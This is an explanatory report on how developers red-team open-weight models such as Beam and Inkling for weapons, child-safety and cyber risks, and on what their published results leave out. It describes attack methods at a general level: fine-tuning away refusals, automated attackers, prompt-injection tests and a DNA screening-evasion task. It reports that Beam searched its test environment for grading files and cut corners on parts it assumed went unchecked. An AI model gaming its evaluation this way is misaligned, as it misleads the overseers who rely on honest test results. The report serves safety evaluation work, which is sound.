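# Red-teaming open-weight AI models for CBRNE, child safety and cyber risks: what it covers and what it misses

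## What is red-teaming of an open-weight model, and how does it differ from testing a closed one?

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to get it to help with something harmful, so that its developer finds the failures before an attacker does. Testers do some of this by hand and use programs to do the rest in greater volume. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Before publishing such a model, some developers red-team it in three areas where a failure could cause grave harm: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons, child sexual abuse, and cyberattacks.

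A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an answer. They are the expensive part of a model, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading one at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, while the developer of an open-weight model posts them online. Meta has done so with its Llama models, DeepSeek with R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, 2026).

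Calling these models "open source", as people often do, overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases leave out the training data or the full code. Without these, outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run the model and to change it.

### A harmless example

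Suppose a developer builds a model for readers of detective novels and does not want it to reveal endings. The training text included the novels, so the endings are in the weights. The developer therefore fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further. The new training examples are conversations in which a user asks who did it and the model politely declines to say. Such a reply is called a refusal.

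One member of the red team asks the model outright for the murderer's name and doesn't get it. Another gets the name through a long conversation about the plot. The testers record this, and the developer adds similar conversations to the next round of training. The testers also check whether the model refuses harmless requests, such as a request to name the author. Meta warned in its documentation for Llama 3 that refusing harmless requests "could even be harmful in certain contexts", and a developer can always raise the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that the model declines) by making the model less useful.

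Then the developer publishes the weights. Anyone who wants spoilers can now fine-tune the model on conversations in which the correct reply names the murderer. This attacker doesn't need a cleverly worded prompt, because the weights still contain the endings and the earlier training only taught the model to refuse to reveal them. Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals by accident, for example when someone trains the model to write livelier book reviews. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users unintentionally weakened real safeguards this way, and standard evaluations often failed to flag the change.

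### Ability, refusal and alteration

It takes separate tests to establish whether the endings are in the weights, whether the model produces them when asked, and whether it would produce them after retraining. Published reports do not always distinguish these questions.

A capability test measures what a model can do, not what it will do when asked, and the two can differ widely. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on cyber and biology tasks. It found that GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by a matter of months. GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those involving knowledge that can be used for good or harm), which a capability score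 alone would not have shown.

When a capability test counts only right answers, a refusal is scored as a mistake, and a cautious model can look less capable than it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores with and without refusals for one advanced biology test. Beam got 37.9% of all the questions right, or 39.8% once Reflection excluded the ones it refused. The gap is small because Beam refused only about one question in twenty. If a model refused half the questions, its raw score would be nearly useless as a measure of ability.

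The question testers can most easily overlook is what a model could do after someone alters it. Reflection groups its tests of Beam into capability, adherence to its safety policies, and robustness under adversarial pressure. But testing whether a model resists adversarial prompts still measures only its refusals, because the weights haven't changed. To learn what an altered model could do, testers have to do what an attacker with the weights could do. They train the refusals away, which is called adversarial fine-tuning, and run the capability tests on the resulting helpful-only variant, which complies with every request. Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight Inkling models, built such variants before release because, as it explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, refusals are not a durable safeguard once users can remove them.

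Altering a model can also add abilities. If a developer kept a novel out of the training text, the model could not reveal the novel's ending until somebody fine-tuned it on that text. Whether a test of the altered model is fair therefore depends on how much effort and expertise the testers put into it, because almost any model will look safe after a weak attempt.

### What the developer gives up on release

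When customers can reach a model only through its developer's servers, the model's refusals are one of several barriers to misuse. Filters can screen both requests and answers. Staff can watch for patterns of misuse, check who their customers are and close accounts. If these measures fail, the developer can patch or withdraw the model. A red team testing a closed model can reasonably attack the whole system, because a real attacker would face it too.

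Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all the protection that surrounds a closed model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who run the model at home can trivially switch off any filters shipped with the weights, and that nobody can monitor use centrally or ban accounts. Only the safeguards in the weights themselves remain, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo them in any model. On this view, the most a developer can hope for is to make removing them burdensome. Licence terms add little. Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use, but Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that its models served Chinese military purposes.

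Developers also can't recall an open-weight model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month when they wrote. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual misusers, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. A developer can also publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

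This changes the test in two ways. First, testers have to attack the bare weights, and altered copies of them, to learn what an attacker could do. Some published evaluations have a different purpose. For everyday uses of Llama 4 such as chatbots, Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct* (2025) describes tests of the model combined with Llama Guard 3, a separate filter that screens prompts and answers. Those tests are useful to a company building a legitimate product, which will presumably keep the filter on, but they have little bearing on someone who leaves it out.

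The timing of testing also differs. The developer of a closed model can keep learning from real traffic after launch and fix the problems it finds. With an open-weight model, only problems found before release can be fixed in every copy. Outsiders keep testing after release, often very well. Thinking Machines observes that researchers understand how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. But these later findings improve the next model more reliably than the one already released.

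Closed models can be attacked in all these ways too, including with clever prompts. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's own servers, and researchers have used such services to draw out harmful behaviour, although the developer can still monitor use and revoke access. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the same control over them as someone who downloads open ones. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

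### Marginal and residual risk

Some danger nearly always remains after testing, and developers describe it with two terms that are easy to confuse. One is residual risk, which is what remains after all the safeguards and fixes are in place. In the detective example, it is the chance that a reader can still get the murderer's name out of the model. For an open-weight release, an honest estimate has to include readers who retrain the model.

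Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. If ten other models already provide the same dangerous information, an eleventh adds almost no marginal risk, even if it provides that information readily. A model can therefore have a large residual risk and a tiny marginal one. Reflection and Thinking Machines both justified their releases by arguing that the marginal risk was low, as did Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model for writing and reasoning about code. Whether that is a good enough reason is disputed, partly because small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

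Any claim about a model's marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. A common measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point measures uplift against what a person could find in ordinary public sources, such as through a search engine, and Meta likewise compared Llama 3 with web search in 2024. Two years later, Reflection and Thinking Machines were comparing their models mainly with other open-weight models. This is a more lenient baseline, since those models may already offer much more help than a search engine.

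### Where the three domains come from

The grouping of weapons, child safety and cyberattack goes back to Meta's model cards, the documents a developer publishes to describe a model. In the Llama 3 card, dated 18 April 2024, Meta listed three "critical risks": CBRNE, cyber security and child safety. For Llama 3.1, Meta described much the same group as matters of "public safety and critical infrastructure". The Llama 4 card of April 2025 kept all three.

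Neither card gives reasons for choosing these three domains, but the likely ones are easy to see. The harms are severe and hard or impossible to reverse, which matters more when the developer cannot recall the model. The law also already covers all three. Meta's use policy for Llama 3 bans child exploitation, malicious code and weapons development, and refers to American arms-export rules and the duty to report abuse material. Otherwise, the domains are less alike than grouping them together suggests.

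With weapons, the fear is of mass casualties, but an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Testers therefore need to measure how much closer a model's answer brings someone to succeeding, which is why Meta had outside experts run an uplift test on Llama 3. For Llama 4, Meta's heading still named all five kinds of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), but the capability evaluations described under it dealt with chemical and biological ones.

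Child sexual abuse material is different because the content is itself the crime. An offender has no later step at which to fail, and the same law binds the testers. Meta wrote that it assessed the model's "capability" to produce harmful outputs in this area, but its experts must have been testing willingness at least as much, since writing such text takes no rare knowledge. Llama 3 and Llama 4 produce only text and code, but Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material.

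Cyber skills are routinely used for defense, because finding a vulnerability is the first step to both exploiting it and fixing it. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Such findings help whichever side gets them first, attackers or defenders. A model that refused all such work would also refuse to help the people who patch systems. Meta's tests changed between Llama 3 and Llama 4. For Llama 3, Meta measured how often the model suggested insecure code and how readily it complied with requests to help in an attack. For Llama 4, it tested whether the model was capable enough to make a catastrophic attack possible.

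Later reports group these risks differently. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) lists chemical and biological risks first in its contents, followed by cybersecurity. Thinking Machines had outside testers examine CBRN (without explosives) together with cyber, put child safety with suicide and eating disorders under the heading of vulnerable users, and added loss of control, which means behaviour such as scheming or sabotage by the model. Reflection's formal list for Beam consists of biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offense, and Reflection rated the risk "Limited" in all four. That rating does not cover child safety or nuclear weapons, which appear further down among 15 categories of content that Beam should refuse, or explosives, which have no entry of their own.

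## What does a pre-release campaign consist of, and how much of it is published?

Before releasing Beam, Reflection had its own staff and hired testers attack it, and paid a security company to run automated attacks. It also ran many standard tests to compare Beam's scores with those of other models. Reflection described this work in the safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

### Who tested Beam

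Two companies, Handshake and Mercor, supplied the outside testers. Handshake's testers spent 1,000 hours and Mercor's spent 500. Both groups covered the same 13 kinds of harm, including biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offense and child safety, as well as copyright, privacy and adult sexual content. Reflection doesn't break down the hours by category, but an even split would give each about 115 hours, or roughly three weeks of one person's work. The testers also divided their time among several versions of the model, including versions of a "teacher" model that Reflection trained for safety and then used to train Beam. How much time they spent on the final Beam is unknown.

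Reflection's internal red team made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, with help in some categories from attack programs the company had built. The team used a list of 19 families of attack, which include claiming a role or authority and splitting a task into smaller pieces. The attempts covered at least eight kinds of harm, so if the team had spread them evenly, each pairing of attack family and harm would have had about 13. Some of the testing took place on Reflection's customer-facing platform, which a person running the weights at home would not be using.

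The largest volume of attacks came from the security company Gray Swan, which used an automated attacker called Shade. Shade's attacker models learned from many known strategies, including some that people had used in Gray Swan's public contests. In each scenario, Shade had a specific harmful goal and up to 200 attempts, which it could spread over several conversations. For the weapons and cyber scenarios, a judge scored each answer against a weighted list of criteria. A biology answer needed 13 of 18 points to count as a success, so a vague or incomplete answer would usually fail. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan used 100 scenarios for cyber and 50 each for biology, chemistry and general harmful content, which allows up to 50,000 attempts in total.

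Reflection says the biology and chemistry sets contain 50 scenarios each, but its counts by topic add up to 150 for each set. The topic counts may describe a larger pool from which Gray Swan drew. Explosives got some attention, since 35 of the 150 chemistry tasks concern them.

Other organisations each supplied or ran tests in a single field. Irregular, which evaluates the security abilities of AI models, gave Reflection a set of 50 hacking challenges to run and also ran its own evaluation. Irregular has never released the challenges, so Beam cannot have memorised the solutions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was responsible for most of the biology tests. Nemesys Insights devised the scoring for a trial in which 20 people without scientific training worked on a hypothetical biological task with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

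These tests cover the different weapons very unevenly. For biology, Reflection used four sets of knowledge questions, two sets of tasks for an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a job), 542 prompts for measuring refusals, and the human trial. For chemical weapons, it used one multiple-choice test of 408 questions, Gray Swan's attacks and the refusal tests. For radiological and nuclear weapons, Reflection reports no capability tests, only tests of whether Beam would refuse.

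Much of the campaign had little to do with weapons, child abuse or cyberattack. Gray Swan also tested Beam against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page hijack an agent. The tests above are meant to protect other people from misuse by Beam's users, but this one protects the users themselves. In another trial, which was still under way when Reflection published its report, Beam ran a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office. Andon Labs monitored it for attempts to deceive people or gather more resources than the business needed.

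### What each kind of tester finds

A red team needs specialists mainly to tell a dangerous answer from a confident wrong one. Few specialists are also good at manipulating a chatbot, so Reflection used them largely to prepare the tests. For example, two outside scientists helped Nemesys Insights choose and weight the scoring criteria for the human trial, and the group left out several key criteria in case the scoring sheet became useful to an attacker. For child safety, subject specialists wrote Reflection's prompts together with people who knew how to put pressure on a model.

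Hired testers can try approaches that aren't on a predefined list and notice failures that the scoring rules don't cover, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then helps anyway. But what they find depends heavily on their expertise. Reflection doesn't describe the qualifications of the Handshake and Mercor testers, so an outsider can't tell whether the people who tested the model on biological weapons were biologists or people who wouldn't have recognised a correct answer.

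Because an automated attacker can keep trying, it can find failures that a fixed set of tests misses. On Reflection's fixed set of test conversations, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful cyber requests. Yet the *Beam Model Technical Report* also records that Gray Swan's automated attacker found a way through in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry. An attacker trained on known strategies may still miss a new one, and if its judge wrongly marks a harmful answer as harmless, nobody may ever look at it.

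Benchmarks are best for comparing models because they use the same questions for each one. Reflection ran its automated biology tests three times each on Beam and 12 other open-weight models, which would be far too expensive with human attackers. Its in-house suite, Iris Safety Evaluations, includes 100 human-written conversations for each of 15 kinds of harm, and about half of the conversations are adversarial. A model sorts the answers into categories such as refusals and redirections. Reflection checked this model's labels against those of human annotators on 600 answers, and they matched the human majority 91.5% of the time. A developer can also rerun a benchmark during training to see whether improving one behavior has made another worse.

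But fixed questions don't allow testers to follow up on a partial answer, and the scoring may miss forbidden content outside the visible answer. Ubicloud, a cloud company that tested three open-weight models, found cases in which a model refused or stayed on task in its visible answer but included the forbidden content in its written reasoning. A benchmark that grades only the visible answer would pass such a response. This is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone who runs the weights can read the reasoning in full.

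For three of the biology tests, Reflection used a jury of three models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) to grade the answers. All three were also among the 13 models under test, so each helped grade its own answers. This is an odd arrangement, although the other two jurors limit any resulting bias.

Some of the testers also contributed to the training. Handshake and Mercor wrote conversations for Reflection's in-house suite, and Reflection trained its models on failures that their red-teamers had found. Gray Swan supplied some of the attack data for Beam's safety training and later tested the result. Training on known failures is legitimate and much better than ignoring them, but a model trained on one company's attacks will probably hold up better against that company than against other testers. Gray Swan's results may therefore make Beam look somewhat safer than it is. The safety section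 of the *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't mention any check for overlap between the vendors' training data and their tests.

### From results to a rating

Beam's four "Limited" ratings come from Reflection's own Open Safety Framework. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers the same four risks but treats chemical and biological risks as one area. Neither framework rates child safety. But Reflection also used its in-house suite to inform launch decisions outside the framework, so a harm without a rating could in principle still have held back Beam's release.

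Reflection defines "Limited" as causing "no material shift in the offense-defense balance" and no material expansion of existing threats, compared with similar open-weight models. The only other level described in the report is "Critical". For cyber offense, a model would be Critical if it contributed decisively to a catastrophic attack or to a broad erosion of defenses, in a way that neither a released open model nor a poorly safeguarded frontier model could have done. A model could fall between these definitions by shifting the balance materially but not decisively, and it isn't clear from the report how Reflection would classify it.

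Reflection, which wanted to release Beam, rates each area by judgement. It first looks at the area's test results and compares Beam with other open-weight models. It then weighs what it calls broader societal factors. For biological weapons, these include the practical barriers that a model can't remove and the existing availability of similar models. For cyber offense, they include the benefit of an open release to defenders. Reflection has no formula for combining these considerations, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no score at which "Limited" would stop applying.

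Beam's "Limited" rating depends mostly on the comparison with other models, and doesn't mean that Beam knows little about dangerous biology. On SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam got 61% of the questions right, the highest score of the 13 models and about twice the reference score for human experts. But four other models scored within about a point of Beam, which makes its contribution immaterial by Reflection's definition.

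The cyber rating has the best outside support. Irregular concluded from its own evaluation that Beam, "in its tested form", did not materially alter the cyber threat landscape. That qualification is sensible because an attacker can use Beam in another form.

Loose definitions are common in this field. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and many elements were missing or under-specified. According to the study, low scores may be natural for such a young field. It also notes that new legislation increasingly uses these frameworks to hold companies to account, which makes the vagueness harder to excuse.

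### What developers publish

A result may be missing from a developer's report because the developer didn't run the test or because it kept the result private. Both happened with Beam. Reflection says it left CBRN and offensive cyber out of its in-house tests of tool-using agents because realistic simulations were difficult and other evaluations covered those areas. It reports 1,500 hours of hired red-teaming and 2,000 internal attempts, but not how often the attacks succeeded in any category. It also lists the topics of its tests on child sexual abuse without giving results. Reflection could publish the number of successes in each category without helping attackers, as long as it withheld the successful prompts.

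Reflection recommends Beam as a base for fine-tuning but reports no test of a version fine-tuned to remove its refusals. It is unclear whether Reflection skipped this test or ran it without reporting it. There may be more information in the Open Safety Framework and a separate Beam Safety Technical Report, which a Reflection AI job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, refers to as already published.

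For Inkling, Thinking Machines did almost the reverse. It gave four organisations early access and a distinct job each:

- Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's policies.
- Handshake AI, which also worked on Beam, tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in CBRN and cyber.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

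In its internal tests, the company paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. It also tested the helpful-only variants, whose behavior is arguably the most important thing to know about an open-weight model.

But Thinking Machines gives only conclusions in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The outside testers found either no abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open-weight models or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. These are different findings, and the company doesn't say which applies to which area. It also gives no scores, hours or numbers of attempts. Readers of the Beam report can check some of Reflection's reasoning and disagree with it, but for Inkling they have to trust Thinking Machines' summary, even though its campaign may well have been better designed.

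Before either of these, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to bring out its worst-case abilities in biology and cyber, and published a paper on the method and results. Thinking Machines credits that paper as a basis for its own fine-tuning study. OpenAI then invited the public to attack the released model. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes the contest, which had a prize pool of $500,000 and asked for vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before. A contest like this can attract far more people than a company could hire, but they find vulnerabilities only after the weights have been released.

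The table compares these campaigns with those for two Meta models, Llama 4 and the more recent Muse Glimmer, and with third-party tests of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.2, from Z.ai. "Not checked" means the comparison does not cover what the developer itself tested and published.

| Model | Tests | Testers | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Abilities in biology, chemistry and cyber; refusals; resistance to attack; child safety | Reflection, Handshake, Mercor, Gray Swan, Irregular | Many scores; for hired and internal red-teaming, only the amount of effort; no test of a fine-tuned Beam reported |
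| Inkling | CBRN, cyber, general misuse, vulnerable users, loss of control; helpful-only variants | Thinking Machines, Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI, Apollo Research | Conclusions without scores |
| gpt-oss | Biology and cyber abilities after adversarial fine-tuning; public contest after release | OpenAI; contest entrants | A paper on the fine-tuning method and results |
| Llama 4 | Chemical, biological and cyber abilities; child safety; the model combined with a filter | Meta, with subject experts | Descriptions of the tests in the model card, without scores for the three critical risks |
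| Muse Glimmer | Direct tests for some ratings; a stronger sibling's results for others | Meta | Ratings, some of them inferred |
| Kimi K3 | Abilities in biology, chemistry and cyber; refusals | Reflection | Reflection's scores; Moonshot AI's own testing not checked |
| GLM-5.2 | Abilities in biology, chemistry and cyber; refusals | Reflection, SaferAI | Both testers' findings; Z.ai's own testing not checked |

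Meta inferred some of Muse Glimmer's ratings from those of a stronger related model. This is reasonable for abilities, because if the stronger model can't do something dangerous, the weaker one probably can't either. But model rankings vary by subject. In Reflection's tests, Kimi K3 scored highest of 13 models in molecular biology but five points below Inkling in virology. The inference doesn't work for refusals, which depend on each model's own safety training. An outside measurement is more useful here. In Reflection's tests, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of SecureBio's high-risk biology prompts, more than any other model in the comparison, including Beam.

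The table's evidence for the Chinese models also comes from tests by outsiders. These tests show how a model behaves, but not whether its developer knew this before release. Reflection also competes with the companies whose models it tested, and it chose the tests. Work by more disinterested testers is scarce. Ubicloud wrote that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist", and believed that its own was the first public one to cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Reflection's comparison now includes all three. Reflection has promised to release its in-house test suite, which would let competitors run the same conversations and dispute the scores.

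## How are chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks tested?

Testers can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so they measure abilities that a person would need to build one. They give the model exam questions about laboratory work and computer-based design problems. They also check whether it refuses dangerous requests, and occasionally they have untrained people try to use it. Reflection did all of this with Beam for biological weapons and much less for the other kinds. Tests that most closely resemble real misuse would provide the most useful evidence, but they are also the slowest and most expensive, so they have produced the least.

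### Knowledge tests

SecureBio contributed to all four sets of biology questions that Reflection used. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about how to fix failed virus experiments, which takes practical experience as well as textbook knowledge. It leaves out overtly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has similar questions about a few groups of pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse.

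Each question in these two tests has four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out the correct ones. Reflection used exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the model selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. A model that picks two of three correct statements gets no credit, the same as one that picks only incorrect statements. The final score is the share of questions answered perfectly. Guessing hardly helps, because a question with four statements has 16 possible answers and one with ten has 1,024.

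On this measure, Beam scored 52% in virology, against 21.1% for human experts. On the human pathogen test it scored 61%, against a reference of 31%. It also beat the expert references in general molecular biology (48.5% against 33%) and on advanced questions that require very rare knowledge (37.9% against 14%).

This result doesn't make Beam a better virologist than the experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts taking tests of this kind had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up but not consult colleagues. A scientist with a failed experiment usually has more time and can ask others in the lab for help. But the comparison also favors the experts in one way, because on the human pathogen test they answered only questions in their own specialities, while Beam had to answer all 100. Reflection also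 left out 172 of the 279 virology questions because they require images, and SecureBio considers visual knowledge essential in a virology laboratory.

Refusals also lower these scores by an unknown amount, because Reflection didn't count them on the three exact-match tests. The effect can be large. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the human pathogen questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Beam probably refused far fewer, given how rarely it refused the advanced questions, but 61% is still more likely to understate its knowledge than overstate it. Meta handled refusals more thoroughly when it tested Muse Spark, the closed model behind its Meta AI assistant. According to the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, testers switched to a helpful-only version wherever refusals were frequent enough to distort the results.

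All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference on the human pathogen test, and the worst of them scored 48.3%. The test can still rank models, but it can't show which ones are dangerous, because nobody knows what score would indicate danger. Meta and Reflection reached different conclusions from similar scores. Muse Spark scored 55.7% on Meta's run of the test, about five points below Beam. Meta decided that without safeguards Muse Spark probably reached its "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons, while Reflection rated Beam "Limited".

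This is partly because the two companies asked different questions. Meta asked whether the model could contribute substantially to an attack, while Reflection asked whether Beam would add much to what other open models already offer. Meta also built private tests of the main bottlenecks in acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon, and ran them on an isolated computer cluster. Reflection doesn't report evidence of this kind. Muse Spark scored 50% on the biological part of Meta's tests. Meta also tested three open-weight models for comparison, and one that it doesn't name scored 56.3%. Anyone can run that model without safeguards.

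### Design tasks on a computer

A model that answers questions well may still fail at a job with many steps, so Reflection also used two tasks from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, in which the model works as an agent with biology software. Fragment Design tests whether the model can plan pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join together, which is routine work in legitimate research. Screening Evasion has a more obviously harmful purpose. It tests whether the model can get an order past the checks DNA suppliers use to detect dangerous sequences.

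Each task had ten targets, and Reflection gave every model three attempts at each. On the fragment design task, which a program graded, Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed (82.1%), ranking eleventh of the 13 models. Reflection excluded two more attempts because Beam ran out of time, and counting them as failures would lower its pass rate to 77%. On Screening Evasion, which a jury of models graded, Beam averaged 27.9% and again ranked eleventh.

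These results are poor by the group's standards, but they improve if a user can try more than once. Beam solved all ten fragment problems in at least one of its three attempts. On Screening Evasion, its average rose to 51.6% and its rank to fifth when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts. Someone who has downloaded the model can run it as often as they like, but without the answer key they also have to recognise which attempt is good. A novice would probably get close to the average result, and a specialist closer to the best.

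Beam didn't refuse any attempt at Screening Evasion, though other models have been much more reluctant. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at least partly refused 23% of its attempts, even with OpenAI's separate biology filter off, and Meta excluded two closed models from its comparison on this task because they refused so often. Reflection left weapons out of its in-house refusal tests for agents partly on the grounds that other evaluations covered them, but this one found no refusals. Beam had evidently learned to refuse many dangerous questions in conversation, but not a dangerous task like this one.

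A refusal on these tasks may also offer less protection than it appears to. When GPT-5.5 declined to help with Screening Evasion, it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. SecureBio saw the same thing in a set of protein-design tasks, where the model said it couldn't help, then offered a supposedly safer alternative that included much of what the original task had asked for.

The main weakness of the design tasks is that they cover only ten targets, so one lucky or unlucky problem moves a model several places in the ranking. Nobody ordered or assembled any DNA, and the screening software in the test may be easier or harder to defeat than what suppliers use. Beam's low average also reflects its behavior during the test as well as its ability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Beam searching its test environment for files that might contain the grading rules. It found none,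 but in some attempts it cut corners on parts of the task that it assumed nobody would check, and lost marks for it. A person who wanted a working result could ask Beam to complete every part of the task.

### Refusal tests

BioTIER, another SecureBio benchmark, measures only whether a model answers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). A model should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which cover ordinary biology and safe questions about sensitive topics.

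Beam refused 64.6% of the prompts it should refuse. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, and none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. Beam still answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts. This is a good result for an open-weight model, but Beam also answered more than a third of the high-risk requests when they came in a single message, without the persistent pressure a real attacker would apply.

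The prompts that a model should refuse fall into two groups. Marshall and colleagues think that no ordinary user should get answers to the 249 prompts about potential catastrophes, but they would let verified scientists get answers to the other 149, which concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. Beam refused a slightly smaller share of the catastrophe prompts (62.9%) than of the research prompts (67.3%), though the difference may mean nothing. Marshall and colleagues' recommendation is hard to apply to an open-weight model, which cannot verify who is using it.

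Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER on 52 models. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and every open-weight model was in the lower half of that range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts. Most of these were close to the boundary between safe and dangerous topics, which suggests that the model misplaced that boundary rather than refusing biology in general.

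One of those open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, scored very differently depending on who ran the test. Marshall and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 47.1%, while Reflection measured 61.3% on the same March 2026 set of prompts. The two teams used different models as judges and treated empty answers differently. Reflection counted an empty answer as a refusal, while Marshall and colleagues graded the model's written reasoning when they could recover it. Either difference, or the way each team ran the model, might explain some of the gap. The gap of 14 points is much larger than the three points separating Beam from gpt-oss-120b in Reflection's ranking.

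Scores for closed models can also change between tests. When Marshall and colleagues retested four of them a few weeks later, three scores had changed by at least 12 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had begun blocking requests before they reached the model, while GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A downloaded model won't change in this way.

A high refusal rate can hide a serious gap. Marshall and colleagues found one topic, which they don't name for safety reasons, on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt. It accounted for more than 40% of the failures of the four best models. One model's refusals also protect the public only if other models refuse too, because someone who can't get an answer from Beam can ask DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Including prompts that other models answered hardly increased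 that total.

That description is slightly pessimistic because BioTIER doesn't check the quality of answers. It counts wrong answers, and incomplete ones with warnings attached, the same as correct ones if they contain the kind of information requested. The test therefore puts an upper limit on how often a model gives dangerous help in reply to these prompts, but not on how useful that help would be. The limit holds only until someone trains the model to stop refusing.

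### Beam's trial with 20 novices

Uplift is a change in what people can do, but none of the tests described so far involves a person. Reflection ran one small trial to measure it. An outside company recruited 20 people with no education beyond undergraduate level and no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write, but not carry out, a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with the model as their only source of information.

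A specialist graded each plan on 14 weighted criteria, which made up 80% of the final score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages before it failed. The mean score was 0.4 in the Beam group and 6.6 in the Kimi K3 group, but the median was zero in both, since nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, and without that person the group's mean would have been about 1.

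Reflection acknowledges most of the trial's limitations, including the small sample, the single pathogen and the lack of statistical significance. It still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", which the trial can't show.

The trial's most basic problem is that every participant had an AI model. Measuring uplift requires a group without one, for example with only a search engine. If that group had scored zero every time, even the few points scored in this trial might represent uplift. If it had averaged 5, Beam would have lowered people's scores. The trial only compares two models with each other, and they could perform about equally because both are useless or because both help a little.

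The sample is also too small to rule out a substantial effect. One of the ten people using Beam scored above zero, but if the true rate among such novices were 30%, a group of ten would still produce one non-zero score or none about 15% of the time. At 45%, roughly the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval, this would happen about 2% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with anything from almost no such novices making progress with Beam to nearly half of them doing so. A non-zero score isn't a working plan, but the claim that Beam offers no material help needs stronger evidence than this.

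The task may also have been too hard to reveal a difference. When 17 of 20 people score zero, the test can't distinguish someone who learned nothing from someone who learned a lot but not enough to meet any of the criteria.

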